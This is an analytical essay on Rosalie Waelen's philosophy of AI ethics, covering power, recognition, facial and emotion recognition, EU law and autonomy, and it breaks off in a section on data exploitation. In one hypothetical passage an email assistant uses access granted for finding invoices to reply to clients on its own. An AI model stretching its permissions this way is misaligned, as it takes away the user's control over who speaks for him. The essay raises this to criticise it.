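# Rosalie Waelen on autonomy and emancipation in AI ethics

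## 2022: AI ethics principles reread as concerns about power

AI ethics studies how artificial intelligence affects individuals and societies, and what developers, companies and governments ought to do about it. The philosopher Rosalie Waelen argues that its many topics share one underlying concern, protecting human emancipation, and that AI's power over people should be judged by its effect on their autonomy. She received her doctorate from the University of Twente in 2023 and, according to the University of Bonn (2025), has been a researcher at Bonn's Sustainable AI Lab since that year. In *Existentialists wanted* (2026), an essay published while she was still at Bonn, she complains that philosophers of AI write a great deal about ethics but hardly ever tell ordinary users how to live.

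Waelen's argument starts with *Why AI ethics is a critical theory* (2022). AI ethics at the time usually took the principled approach, in which an organisation draws up a list of principles, such as transparency, fairness and privacy, and asks developers to respect them. Such lists have no legal force. Waelen claimed that the principles share an aim which the organisations rarely state, and that this aim makes AI ethics a kind of critical theory.

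### Critical theory and the four kinds of power

Critical theory is social theory that studies power to help people overcome domination. The term refers primarily to the work of the Frankfurt School, a group of philosophers that Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno founded in the early 1930s, inspired by Marx's demand that philosophers change the world as well as interpret it. Horkheimer wanted philosophers to work with historians, economists and psychologists to find out what keeps people unfree and how it came about. Among later members, Jürgen Habermas wrote on democracy and communication, Axel Honneth on the struggle of social groups for recognition, and Rainer Forst on justice. In a wider sense, the term also covers feminist and post-colonial theories, which study the domination of particular groups.

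Following Forst, Waelen defines emancipation as overcoming the social domination of a person or group. Empowerment, a related term, means an increase in what people can do. Empowerment doesn't always bring emancipation. A smartphone, for example, can let a worker do more without reducing her employer's power over her.

Critical theorists also have a characteristic method, immanent critique. They start from how things stand and what a practice promises, rather than from a picture of an ideal society. Waelen (2023) explains in her dissertation, *The Power of Computer Vision*, that for AI this means asking whether technologies built to empower people also disempower them.

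All this requires a definition of power, and philosophers disagree about it. Robert Dahl said in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Peter Morriss objected that definitions like Dahl's confuse power with its use, since a capacity may never be used. Other theorists focus on institutions rather than individual actors, or, like Michel Foucault, on the kind of person that power produces. Waelen follows Mark Haugaard, who treats power as a family of related concepts and keeps any that helps explain something the others don't.

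Waelen distinguishes four kinds of power. Dispositional power is the capacity to bring about significant outcomes. Empowerment means gaining this capacity, and disempowerment means losing it. Episodic power is one party's exercise of power over another, for example by force, coercion or manipulation. Systemic power is the power in laws, norms, markets and institutions. Constitutive power shapes the behaviour, beliefs and identity of the people who live under it.

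A bank that scores loan applicants by algorithm can illustrate all four kinds of power. An applicant who cannot find out why the bank refused her lacks dispositional power. The bank exercises episodic power if it uses what it knows about her to steer her into a worse loan. If every lender relies on similar scores and the law allows it, the power is systemic. If she begins to base her spending and her opinion of herself on the score, the power becomes constitutive. None of this requires the algorithm to have intentions. Waelen treats AI as an instrument through which people exercise power, or as something that changes power relations without anybody intending it.

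### From eleven principles to one aim

Waelen takes the evidence for her 2022 argument from a survey, *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of guidelines, sorted their contents into eleven clusters of values and counted how many documents mentioned each. Waelen goes through the clusters and asks what kind of power is at issue in each.

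Transparency is the most common principle, appearing in 73 documents. According to the survey, it is meant to reduce harm, improve people's dealings with AI systems, build trust and support democracy. Waelen argues that the demand for transparency is fundamentally a demand for empowerment. Someone who gets a comprehensible account of how a system uses her data, or why it turned her down, gains what Waelen calls epistemic agency, meaning that she knows how AI affects her and can better control both her information and those effects. Knowledge and control are capacities, and the capacity to bring about significant outcomes is dispositional power. The argument is weakest on control, because a loan applicant may learn exactly why the model marked her down and still have no way to appeal.

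Justice and fairness (68 documents) cover the worry that some countries and groups will enjoy the benefits of AI while others bear the burdens, and the worry that systems trained on unrepresentative data will discriminate, for instance by repeatedly flagging members of one group as potential criminals. Waelen adds solidarity here, the demand that those who gain most from AI share with those who lose by it, such as workers whose jobs disappear. These cases all concern who has power over whom. Forst holds that the question of power is central to justice, and Waelen concludes that justice is about acceptable power relations, sometimes between two parties but mostly across a whole society. A principle of justice serves emancipation by protecting the people exposed to such power and giving them equal room to develop themselves. But deciding which power relations are acceptable already requires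 some view of what is just, and the analysis of power does not supply one.

Guidelines mostly discuss privacy (47 documents) as data protection, and philosophers commonly define it either as control over one's information or as restricted access to it. Waelen argues that on both definitions privacy is a dispositional power, the capacity to decide who may know what about oneself. AI systems threaten that capacity by collecting personal data in large quantities and of new types. This argument works well for privacy as control, but less well for privacy as restricted access, which is a condition people are in rather than a power they hold. A man who publishes his own medical file, for example, has fully exercised his control over it but has little privacy left.

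The table gives all eleven clusters with Waelen's reading of each.

| Principle | Guidelines naming it (of 84) | Reading in terms of power |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Empowerment: knowing and controlling how AI affects one |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Protection, mostly from systemic power |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | Protection of people who cannot avoid AI |
| Responsibility | 60 | Protection from abuse of the power relations AI creates |
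| Privacy | 47 | Empowerment: control over one's information |
| Beneficence | 41 | As for non-maleficence |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Empowerment (self-rule) and protection (non-interference) |
| Trust | 28 | Protection: A holds power over B, and B need not fear its misuse |
| Sustainability | 14 | None in 2022; a poor fit in 2023 |
| Dignity | 13 | None |
| Solidarity | 6 | As for justice |

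Autonomy, which later becomes central to Waelen's work, is one of eleven principles in the 2022 paper, and fewer than half of the guidelines name it. It becomes the standard for judging power only in her dissertation, where she defines it as having two parts, self-legislation and self-development. The 2022 paper also covers debates that the guidelines leave out, such as the moral status of machines and existential risk, because, in Waelen's view, they too concern where humans stand in relation to AI's power.

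Waelen's final premise is that critical theorists want to change society as well as diagnose it, and that people who work in AI ethics likewise want to change how others build and use AI. Because the two fields share this practical purpose and an emancipatory aim, she concludes that AI ethics resembles a critical theory or, as she puts it more boldly in her title, is one.

Waelen's own account of critical theory makes the bolder wording hard to defend. Her dissertation gives critical theory three characteristics: a practical purpose, an emancipatory aim and the method of immanent critique. She finds the purpose and the aim in AI ethics. She does not find the method in the principled approach, the dominant way of doing AI ethics, which she says examines AI applications on the basis of problems formulated beforehand. That approach therefore shares at most the goals of critical theory and pursues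 them by a different method.

Whether AI ethics shares critical theory's goal of emancipation depends on whose goals one means. Businesses wrote some of these guidelines, and Waelen lists ethics washing, where a company publishes principles instead of changing anything, among the standard complaints. Such a company does not aim at emancipation, even implicitly. Unlike Waelen, other critics of the field see a gap between it and critical theory. *AI Ethics Needs Good Data* (2021) calls the language of AI ethics "depoliticised" and finds its principles insufficient for questions of justice. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), a review of papers from two of the field's conferences, contrasts abstract theorising with critical work that challenges existing asymmetries of power. In *Power Aware Ethics of AI Manifesto*, Mühlhoff (2025) calls on the ethics of AI to form an alliance with critical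 theories, which assumes that the alliance does not exist yet. Waelen can answer that the concern with power is implicit and that she aims to bring it out. That is a fair defence of a claim about what the principles are good for. But as a description of what the field does, her thesis would need evidence about how people use the principles, which a list of their names and frequencies does not provide.

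### The quarrel with the principled approach

Waelen intends the rereading to answer a criticism Brent Mittelstadt made in 2019. He argued that AI ethics had copied its method from medical ethics without the conditions that make the method work there. Medical ethicists rely on four principles (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice) that serve a common aim, which he said AI principles lack. Waelen replies that AI principles do have a common aim, emancipation and empowerment, but that people had failed to notice it.

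The reply may miss part of the complaint. Doctors share a commitment to their patients' health, which their training and profession enforce. Showing that eleven principles have a common purpose does not show that the engineers and executives who are supposed to apply them share it. For example, a firm that sells surveillance cameras can accept all of Waelen's analysis and keep selling them.

A defender of principles can also do without the common aim. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, agrees with Mittelstadt that AI development is not much like medicine as a profession, but denies that the principled approach needs the comparison. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who developed the four medical principles, derived them from what they call common morality, a set of standards that applies to all human conduct everywhere. Building an AI system is human conduct, so the standards apply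 to it. On this view the principles need no further unifying goal, because their authority comes from nearly everyone already accepting them. A critical theorist will ask how much of this acceptance is itself a product of power, and redescribing the principles as concerns about power does not settle that disagreement.

Ratti mentions Waelen's paper as an example of "principlism-free" ethics, and places it in the same broad category as the principled approach. Both compare the tasks and goals of AI systems with values from outside the technology, and both can do this without examining how the systems work internally. Changing how a system works so that it respects some value is a different job that requires different skills. On this view, the common objection that principles are too abstract to guide engineers, which Waelen repeats, partly amounts to criticizing one kind of ethics for not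 doing the job of another. The same objection would also apply to a power analysis.

In the dissertation she develops her alternative, the critical approach, and claims three advantages for it. First, it can address social problems as well as individual products. Removing bias from a dataset helps the people whom that one system would have harmed, but leaves in place the inequalities and prejudices that caused the bias and will bias the next dataset. Principles direct attention to the product, whereas critical theorists ask how much market power technology companies should have or how the public might gain a say over the industry. This is Waelen's strongest argument, though she admits that her own framework for analysing power may be of little more help with systemic problems than principles are. The help comes from the wider literature of critical theory.

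The second claimed advantage is that power is easier to share between disciplines and to study in practice than contested moral values. In 2022 Waelen claimed that the language of power would suit developers, data scientists, policymakers and lawyers as well as ethicists. By 2023 she had narrowed this to collaboration "at least within the humanities and social sciences". Sociologists and political scientists study power but disagree about what it is, as the four concepts show. It is therefore hard to see why a software engineer should find "systemic power" more tangible than "fairness", for which computer scientists at least have competing measures.

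The last advantage is that AI ethics gains an explicit goal. Someone who knows that privacy and justice both serve emancipation can explain why the field exists and what would count as success. An explicit goal is useful even if Mittelstadt's worry about practitioners' motives remains.

Waelen concedes that principles may be better suited than her critical approach to writing policy guidelines, and she expects that turning the approach into concrete legislation will be difficult. Her paper a year earlier, in 2022, seemed to point the other way, since it said that talk of power would give reformers "a clear target for change". The difficulty seems to lie in critical theory itself. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) describes an "emancipatory ethics" in the spirit of critical theory and says that under it there is no right moral action. It aims instead to expose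 oppression and unequal power so that the people affected can contest them. The same work adds that anyone who reasons from consequences or duties should give these inequalities a central place, which makes emancipatory ethics look like a companion to other theories. Waelen presents the critical approach as an alternative to principles, but her concession fits better with a division of labour in which critics of power identify what is wrong and others write the rules.

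### How much the word "power" can carry

An obvious suspicion is that the 2022 argument is too easy. Almost everything people value either lets them do something or protects them from somebody. If the first counts as empowerment and the second as emancipation, we would expect any list of moral principles to come out as a list of concerns about power.

Waelen's definition of power makes this worse. Following Haugaard, she says that power in general is too broad and vague a concept to explain much, so one should work with the four narrower concepts instead. But the common aim she offers in reply to Mittelstadt needs the broad concept. Privacy is about dispositional power and justice mostly about systemic power, so they are united only by being about power in general. If she keeps to the narrower concepts, her readings of individual principles are informative, but she loses much of the unity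 among them.

AI ethics principles can also be restated in other moral vocabularies. The capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which Ratti uses as a running example, judges social arrangements by what people are freely able to do and be. Transparency, privacy and fairness can be expressed in those terms at least as easily as in terms of power, and probably in terms of well-being too. So restating a principle in terms of power does not show that the principle is fundamentally about power. For that, Waelen would have to show that her translation is better than its rivals. The natural measure is usefulness, a standard she takes from Haugaard, which here means whether the translation reveals something that would otherwise go unseen. Her translation does this for bias, because it draws attention from the dataset to the society that produced it, but it adds less for transparency.

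Waelen's reading of the principles as concerns about power can be tested on a harm that involves no obvious domination. She mentions in passing that a system for analysing medical images could misdiagnose a patient because someone labelled its training data badly. Suppose it misses a tumour. The patient is harmed because she does not get treatment. One can call this disempowerment, since a dying patient loses the capacity to do anything at all, but then every injury is disempowerment and the word no longer identifies a particular kind of harm. One can also say that patients have no choice about AI in hospitals, which is systemic power. This is close to how Waelen handles non-maleficence, where people need protection from AI because it has become inescapable. Yet the missed tumour would be just as bad for a patient who understood the system, agreed to its use and could have gone elsewhere.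 A power analysis can help examine who labelled the images, whose bodies were missing from them and whether patients can challenge a result, but it does not explain why the missed tumour is a harm.

In 2022 Waelen partly admitted this, writing that non-maleficence and beneficence are "perhaps less strongly related to the concept of power than other principles". The dissertation repeats the analysis but drops the caveat without a new argument to justify the change. The caveat matters because 60 of the 84 guidelines name non-maleficence, more than name privacy or autonomy.

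In the dissertation, Waelen also acknowledges a difficulty with sustainability. Social and economic sustainability fit her scheme. Environmental sustainability fits if we value it for the sake of human beings, especially future generations, whose living conditions it protects. It does not fit if we value ecosystems for themselves, and Waelen accepts that she cannot define this principle in terms of power as easily or adequately as the others. This makes her thesis less general, but it also counts in her favour, because it shows that the thesis can fail to fit a value and is not stretched to cover every one.

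Waelen's answer to critics who find AI ethics too Western changed between the two texts. In the 2022 paper, she grants that an ethics based on Daoism, Confucianism or the African philosophy of Ubuntu might care less about the individual's emancipation, or not at all. She then draws on a 2020 study by Danit Gal to discuss what institutions in East Asia have published. South Korea's government proposed publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency as principles in 2018, and Gal finds that the Korean approach clearly ranks humans above machines. The Chinese company Baidu lists equal access and freedom among its principles. Japan differs most from this pattern, with a vision of humans and robots living and evolving together. Waelen concludes that the field as it stands is mostly about emancipation and empowerment, in Asia too.

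This shows only that official documents look alike. Governments and technology companies read one another's guidelines, so their agreement is weak evidence about the philosophical traditions of the people they govern or sell to. Human control over machines also differs from emancipation, because a state can fully control its AI systems and use them to dominate its citizens.

In 2023 Waelen gave a more philosophical answer that did not rely on the guidelines. She argued that emancipation is a goal for groups as well as individuals, so an ethics of the common good can share it. This argument covers a minority or a colonised people struggling against domination. It is less clear that it covers a tradition in which the highest social good is harmony, or the proper performance of one's role towards parents and rulers, since someone who holds such a view may regard certain hierarchies as part of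 a good life. The dissertation does not discuss that case, and the 2022 paper left to further research how far her reading resonates with non-Western approaches.

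## 2022 to 2024: How facial recognition and gender bias affect autonomy

In 2022 Waelen also wrote two papers, one with a co-author, about AI's constitutive power, which is its power to shape people's identity. Both use recognition theory to examine what happens to people's sense of their own worth when AI systems get them wrong.

### Why nobody becomes autonomous alone

Recognition, in this theory, means regard for who a person is. Hegel argued that people need it from their family, from the law and from wider society in order to become autonomous. Axel Honneth and the philosopher Charles Taylor revived the idea in the 1990s. They argued that people see themselves partly from other people's perspective, which affects the goals they think are open to them. A woman whom everybody treats as unable to decide for herself will find it hard to trust her own judgement, however good it is. That weakens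 both parts of what Waelen calls autonomy: self-legislation, the ability to form and follow one's own judgement, and self-development, the ability to form and own one's life story.

Honneth distinguishes three forms of recognition. Love, which includes friendship and care as well as romance, means treating someone's needs and feelings as important. A child first gets it from her parents, and it gives her basic self-confidence. Recognition through rights means respecting someone as a responsible person who can make her own decisions, and it supports her self-respect. Solidarity, which Honneth also calls esteem, means valuing someone's abilities and contributions to society, and it supports her self-esteem.

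Taylor focuses mainly on public life, where he contrasts equal dignity with difference. The civil rights movement demanded equal dignity, meaning the same rights for everyone. Later movements also wanted institutions to acknowledge what sets a group apart, for instance by giving indigenous peoples exclusive land rights or adding a non-binary option to official documents. Waelen matches equal dignity with what Honneth calls rights, and difference with what he calls solidarity.

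Misrecognition is the failure to give people respect, esteem or care. Not every mistake about a person counts as misrecognition. Waelen gives the example of a passport that misspells her name, which need not show a lack of any of these.

### Three failures of facial recognition

In *The struggle for recognition in the age of facial recognition technology* (2022), which became a chapter of her dissertation, Waelen applies the theory to systems that analyse faces. Some identify individuals by comparing a face with a database. Others sort people whose faces are new to the system by age, gender, ethnicity or emotion.

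Several times in the United States, police have used facial recognition to search a database for a face from security footage, and the system has returned a man who had nothing to do with the crime. If a system makes this mistake more often with darker-skinned people, they run a higher risk of false suspicion from a technology that everyone has to live with. Waelen argues that adopting such a system treats them as less than equal members of society. In Honneth's terms, they lack recognition on the basis of rights, which can damage their self-respect.

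The accuracy study Waelen cites here, by Klare and colleagues, is out of date. It found in 2012 that several algorithms matched Black people, women and people aged 18 to 30 less accurately than others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms from developers around the world, reported in 2019 that most face recognition algorithms still differed in accuracy between demographic groups. Accuracy has improved greatly since then. In *Face Recognition* (2026), NIST's Patrick Grother describes broad and lasting gains, and the remaining errors he lists come from very poor images, long-term ageing, children's faces and injuries.

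False match rates are still very unequal. Grother reports how often one algorithm wrongly matches two different men when both are aged 20 to 35 and were born in the same country. With the same threshold for everyone, it did so about once in 24,000 comparisons for men born in Poland, once in 1,600 for Vietnam and once in 1,550 for Ghana, which is roughly fifteen times the rate for Poland. Suppose police used this algorithm and threshold to compare one young man's photograph with those of 100,000 others from his own country. They could expect about 4 false matches if he was Polish and about 65 if he was Ghanaian. A stricter threshold would reduce both numbers, and other algorithms will have different gaps.

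Waelen says the main cause of such bias is a lack of diversity in training data. That explanation fits false matches better than missed matches, where a system fails to match two photographs of the same person. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false matches vary between groups even when the photographs are excellent, and under-representation in the training data can cause this. Missed matches depend heavily on photography, for example on lighting that under-exposes dark skin or a camera not adjusted for very tall or short people. Waelen's other example of misidentification, a phone that repeatedly fails to unlock for its owner, is a missed match, so better training data may not be enough to fix it.

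The second failure is misreading someone's traits. In 2015, Google Photos labelled a selfie of African-American users as "gorillas". Waelen thinks a single incident like this can harm a person's self-esteem and make them wary of uploading pictures. She classes it as a lack of solidarity, though she admits that Honneth had people's contributions to society in mind. It seems to fit better under rights, because calling someone an ape denies that they are an equal human being, which is a more basic insult than undervaluing their achievements.

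In a 2018 study that also concerns traits, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial tools that classify gender. They found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, against 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Grother's figures don't update this result, because they measure whether a system can tell two people apart, not whether it can classify their gender. Some traits may be impossible to detect accurately, even with more data, because they leave no reliable mark on the face. Developers have tried to read sexual orientation and future criminality from faces, which Waelen compares to physiognomy, the old pseudo-science of judging character by appearance.

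Finally, a system can work exactly as its designers intended and still misrecognise people. Waelen imagines a non-binary customer entering a clothing shop where a camera classifies everyone as male or female. It classifies this customer as female, and a screen advertises a discount on dresses. The system has made no error by its designers' standards, so a more accurate version would show the same advertisement. But it has failed to recognise the customer's subjective identity, meaning the traits they identify with.

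Adding a third category would help this customer but would not solve the whole problem. A camera cannot detect how people understand themselves, and Waelen also objects that automatic sorting denies them the chance to explain. A shop assistant might make the same wrong guess, but the customer could correct her. This is the most original of the three cases, since the usual remedies for bias do not address it. It is also the mildest in Waelen's account, because she concedes that most clothing shops already have separate sections for men and women, so the camera adds one more reminder of a stereotype that the customer meets anyway.

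### Gender bias as misrecognition

Waelen and Wieczorek (2022), in *The Struggle for AI's Recognition*, extend the argument from faces to products in general. Digital assistants recognize women's speech less accurately than men's. Many of these assistants have a female name and voice and stay servile no matter how rudely people speak to them. Waelen and Wieczorek argue that this teaches women to behave the same way. For a long time, Apple's health software could not track menstruation, although it tracked many other things. Hiring systems can undervalue women's contributions if they don't credit time spent raising children.

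The paper's main addition is to explain where the misrecognition comes from. Waelen and Wieczorek compare AI to a court, which shapes how two parties treat each other by applying rules that other people made. They do not claim that AI systems intend anything, but biased products likewise pass on, and often strengthen, an existing disregard for women. Larger datasets, assistants without a default voice and more women on design teams would all help, but they would not remove that disregard. Waelen later used this point to criticize the principled approach.

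Honneth's categories do not fit some of these cases well. His examples of violated love are physical abuse and rape. Waelen and Wieczorek widen the category to include neglect, and count a missing feature or a voice assistant that mishears women as neglect of women's needs. But a customer does not depend on Apple as a child depends on a parent. Waelen's paper on facial recognition also treats misidentified faces as a failure of rights that threatens self-respect, while the joint paper treats them as a failure of love and solidarity that threatens self-confidence and self-esteem. Waelen and Wieczorek acknowledge that the three forms do not always fit their cases perfectly. Even so, a theory that links the same error to different injuries gives little guidance to a psychologist looking for them.

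Their suggestion that AI could also build people up raises a harder problem. Netflix selects thumbnails to suit each viewer, so someone who seems to like strong female leads will see more women in the pictures. The authors think this can show female viewers that women matter, but they acknowledge that nudging people towards certain films may infringe their autonomy. They would rather explore this power than reject it. Judith Butler and Lois McNay have criticised Honneth on similar grounds, arguing that recognition can confine people to roles that dominant groups define. The joint paper mentions this criticism in a footnote and leaves it for future work. The criticism applies directly to Netflix, because female viewers have no say in the pictures of women that the company uses to flatter them.

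### Emotion recognition and EU law

Emotion recognition systems infer what people feel from their faces, voices or body language. In *Philosophical Lessons for Emotion Recognition Technology* (2024; abstract on PhilPeople), Waelen argues that these systems embed assumptions about what emotions are, what they are worth and how people express them. She uses the philosophy of emotions to challenge these assumptions.

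Her dissertation had already questioned the first of them, that everyone shows basic emotions with the same facial expressions. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and others doubt this, and if they are right, the systems cannot do what their makers promise. The nature of emotions is also disputed. William James held that an emotion is the feeling of a change in one's body, which sensors might detect. *Digital Emotion Detection, Privacy, and the Law* explains that most philosophers now think emotions also have a cognitive element, because people are angry *about* something or afraid *of* something. A camera in an office may detect a worker's scowl but not what the worker is scowling about.

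Prégent (2026), in *Technosocial risks of 'ideal' emotion recognition technologies*, argues that emotion recognition would carry social risks even if it reliably inferred people's inner states in real time. This disputes the assumption, shared by many defenders of the technology, that social life would improve if feelings were easier to read. It also goes further than the clothing shop example, in which the system got the customer wrong. Waelen notes that emotion recognition could help autistic people in their dealings with others, but that it may also change the norms for how people express their feelings. *Don't go reading my emotions* (2025) calls one version of this change "emotional imperialism", in which a dominant group imposes its emotional norms on a marginalised group and treats that group's own norms as inferior.

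In her 2022 paper, Waelen pointed out that the EU's draft AI Act would ban only the real-time, remote identification of people in public places, not their categorisation. The final Act, whose first bans took effect in February 2025, also prohibits most systems that use biometric data to infer someone's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools as well, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble justifies the ban on emotion recognition by the technology's weak scientific basis and the imbalance of power at work and in education, which is close to Waelen's own reasoning.

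Elsewhere, emotion recognition remains legal. Since August 2026, its users have had to notify the people exposed to it, FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* reports. The Act sets the same duty for biometric categorisation. Both can also count as high-risk, which brings stricter obligations such as risk assessments. The EU has postponed those obligations for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The same amendments added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. These concern intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

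The shop in Waelen's example could still sort its customers into men and women, because gender is not among the traits that the Act forbids systems to infer. The shop would probably face the high-risk obligations from the end of 2027. It would also have to tell customers about the camera, but this notice would not let them correct the label.

### Can a machine misrecognise anyone?

Honneth and Taylor wrote about relations between people, but a camera has no attitude to anyone, so it seems unable to give or withhold regard. Waelen avoids the question of whether AI has agency and takes what she calls a more pragmatic approach, using a distinction drawn by the philosopher Arto Laitinen. On one account, recognition means that one party has adequate regard for another, who need not know about it. Waelen says that only the effect then matters, so if a system's errors damage people's self-worth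 as human disregard does, it makes sense to say that the system misrecognises them. On the other account, recognition has to be mutual, so the person must also see the other party as capable of recognising her. Waelen replies that some people do see machines this way, perhaps more often in Asian societies, where people are said to personify AI more.

The first reply points to an effect, damaged self-esteem, where an attitude is needed. Bathroom scales can have the same effect, but nobody thinks they withhold respect. The second reply shows that people may feel misrecognised by a machine, but they could be mistaken. The joint paper has the better answer, which is that a company selling a product it knows fails for darker-skinned women is itself disregarding them, through the machine.

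The evidence that the psychological harm occurs is thin. In the paper she wrote alone, Waelen says that researchers would have to investigate it empirically. Waelen and Wieczorek admit that it is "a strong claim" that misidentification hampers women's self-confidence and self-esteem. They cite a survey of Instagram users in Singapore, which linked comparing oneself with others to social anxiety and lower self-esteem, and studies in which people felt anxious or powerless after missing their fitness tracker's targets. From these they conclude that it "seems true and clear" that AI can have such effects. But comparing oneself with others on Instagram and missing a fitness target are different experiences from being misheard or misidentified, so for the cases in both papers the harm remains an inference from Honneth's theory.

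Some bias may not produce this kind of injury. If an algorithm shows an advertisement for a well-paid job mostly to men, a woman who never sees it loses an opportunity, but she does not know this and so cannot feel slighted.

A man whom police arrest because of a false match has suffered an injustice even if his self-respect survives, and Waelen also considers unequal treatment wrong apart from its psychological effects. Recognition theory adds the claim about lasting damage to self-development, which researchers could test. For example, they could have a face scanner turn away some volunteers and a human guard turn away others, and tell half of each group that people like them are often refused. They could then compare how all the volunteers rate themselves.

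## 2023: Autonomy as the test of AI's power

Misrecognition is one way AI can damage a person's autonomy. In her 2023 dissertation, Waelen made autonomy the standard for judging all of AI's power over people. Her 2022 paper lacked such a standard and needed one, because few people think that all the power parents have over their children, or employers over their staff, is wrong. Following the philosophers Amy Allen and Seyla Benhabib, Waelen held that a critical theory needs a theory of power to describe society and a theory of autonomy to judge it. Power becomes a moral problem when it significantly compromises someone's autonomy, and emancipation means overcoming such power.

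### Two traditions in one definition

Waelen sorts philosophers' many definitions of autonomy into two groups. The first concerns self-legislation. Kant thought that people are autonomous when they act from duty, following a moral law within themselves rather than one imposed by others. Habermas kept this idea but argued that people have to work out what is right through actual discussion, not by thinking alone. Waelen adds Forst, who bases autonomy on justificatory authority, roughly a person's standing to give and demand reasons for the rules everyone lives under. All these accounts need some notion of rationality, since a judgement needs some basis.

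The second group concerns self-development. Hegel and Marx thought that people realise themselves through work. Benhabib thinks they do so by shaping and telling their own life story, and she does not assume a core self that exists before the story. Waelen adopts Benhabib's view. She also follows feminist philosophers, including Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar. Like recognition theorists, these philosophers hold that self-development requires other people.

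Waelen defines autonomy as a combination of self-legislation and self-development, and she holds that people achieve both in relation to and communication with others. A person can lose some of one while keeping the other. A man may make all his own decisions but lose control of his story because every employer sees him listed as unreliable in a database. A woman who freely joins a strict religious order gives up many daily decisions but still lives a life she chose. Waelen gives no rule for weighing the two parts when they conflict.

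### Four questions about an assistant

Waelen's framework for analysing an AI application has two steps. The first is to ask one question for each kind of power:

- Dispositional: how does the application disempower individuals or groups?
- Episodic: how can someone use it to exercise force, coercion, manipulation, persuasion or authority?
- Systemic: how does it tie into existing relations of power in society?
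- Constitutive: how can it shape people's behaviour, thoughts and identity?

The second step is to ask what each effect does to self-legislation and self-development. An effect that harms neither is not a moral problem, even if it involves power.

Waelen illustrates the first question with voice assistants, which companies advertise as empowering. They save time, but people who no longer sift through information themselves may lose the skill of forming a judgement, and they get fewer chances to follow their own judgement. This weakens self-legislation. Voice assistants also collect personal data, which their makers can use to profile people or pass on to others. Users then have less control over who knows what about them, which weakens self-development.

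Assistants can now do much more. *Assistant or Actor?*, a 2026 study of students using a general-purpose agent, describes systems that send emails, write files and execute commands on their own. A hypothetical example, which is not Waelen's, illustrates all four questions. A freelance translator in 2026 lets such an assistant run his inbox and book his travel.

The assistant empowers him by letting him take on more clients, but it may also disempower him. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how permissions that users give for one purpose can gradually extend to others. If he lets the assistant read his email to find invoices and it later uses that access to answer a client, he no longer decides who speaks for him. Asking him to approve each reply may not be enough. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that having the final choice over what an assistant produces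 does not by itself give a user control over the resulting action. He might approve a polite refusal without knowing that the assistant could have negotiated.

The assistant's maker would exercise episodic power if it accepted money from a hotel chain and steered his bookings towards that chain. This would be manipulation if he believed the assistant was just looking for the best room. A slightly more expensive hotel would hardly affect his autonomy, but steering his choice of pension in the same way could change the course of his life.

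The systemic effect could arise without anyone wronging him. If most translators use assistants, clients may come to expect an answer within minutes, and he will lose work if he stops using his. The companies that make assistants will then have changed how his profession works without translators having a say.

Finally, after a year of approving drafts, he may write like the assistant and believe he is bad at writing difficult letters. He may also consider fewer options. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) notes that chatbots usually give a single response, in an authoritative tone, and rarely signal that it is open to debate. This constitutive effect is the hardest to evaluate, because outside influences also shaped his old style and opinions.

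### From one user to a whole society

The last two questions link individuals to social structures. Systemic power determines who can act on whom and what options people have. An employer can film his staff, for instance, because the law permits it and the staff would struggle to find other jobs. Constitutive power affects how people judge their options, and can make an arrangement look like the only one possible.

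Waelen's main example is surveillance capitalism, Shoshana Zuboff's term for the business of collecting data about people's behaviour and selling predictions of what they will do. Waelen agrees with Zuboff that large technology companies have led people to believe that digital services cannot work any other way. Citizens then lose collective self-legislation, the ability to decide together which technologies to adopt and what kind of capitalism to have. Waelen's argument improves on an ethics that considers only individual consent, because every user could understand and accept the terms even if their society never decided whether it wanted the business. But citizens have not lost this ability entirely, since elected representatives decided such a question when the EU banned emotion recognition in most workplaces.

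Waelen applied the framework to computer vision, the branch of AI that analyses images and video. Her survey lists 21 issues in four tables: six for dispositional power, five for episodic, six for systemic and four for constitutive. These counts are a poor measure of the amount of harm, because one camera can appear in several tables.

Workplace surveillance software, for example, can detect whether employees chat with colleagues or smile at customers, and record how long they spend at their desks. Waelen grants that employers may reasonably check that people do their work, but she objects that automated monitoring keeps employees from following their own judgement and doing a job well of their own accord. It also signals distrust, which can spoil their pride in the work. In the table on constitutive power, she adds that people under surveillance may internalise the rules and so keep obeying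 them when nobody is watching.

Home cameras can increase one person's autonomy and reduce another's. A system that detects falls lets an elderly man depend less on his carers. A similar system lets parents who are out watch their children at home, which leaves the children less of the freedom they need to develop. Waelen says that the impact of power on autonomy must be proportional to be acceptable, but she does not explain how to judge proportionality. Discussing insurers who film their customers' driving, she writes that people should drive safely but that "it still seems wrong to be forced to do so". Speed limits also force people to drive safely, and pedestrians depend on them. Condemning the insurer while keeping speed limits requires weighing the driver's autonomy against other people's safety.

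The survey also includes the environmental impact of storing and processing data. Waelen acknowledges that the main harm here is environmental, but adds that the AI industry also violates self-legislation, because activists "do not stand a chance" against it. This link is weak, because the emissions would be the same if the activists got a fair hearing and lost the vote. She could have argued that droughts and floods destroy the homes and livelihoods around which people build their lives. That would connect environmental damage to self-development, but only where the damage hurts people. Waelen concedes that her framework covers only effects on human beings, the same limit that made sustainability a poor fit for her reading of the principles.

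### Does collecting data exploit people?

In chapter 8 of the dissertation, Waelen asks whether companies exploit people by collecting data about them. Marx held that workers, who own no means of production, have to sell their labour to capitalists, who exploit them by keeping part of the value it creates. In 2014 Christian Fuchs applied this to social media, arguing that users do unpaid labour because they produce the data that platforms sell.

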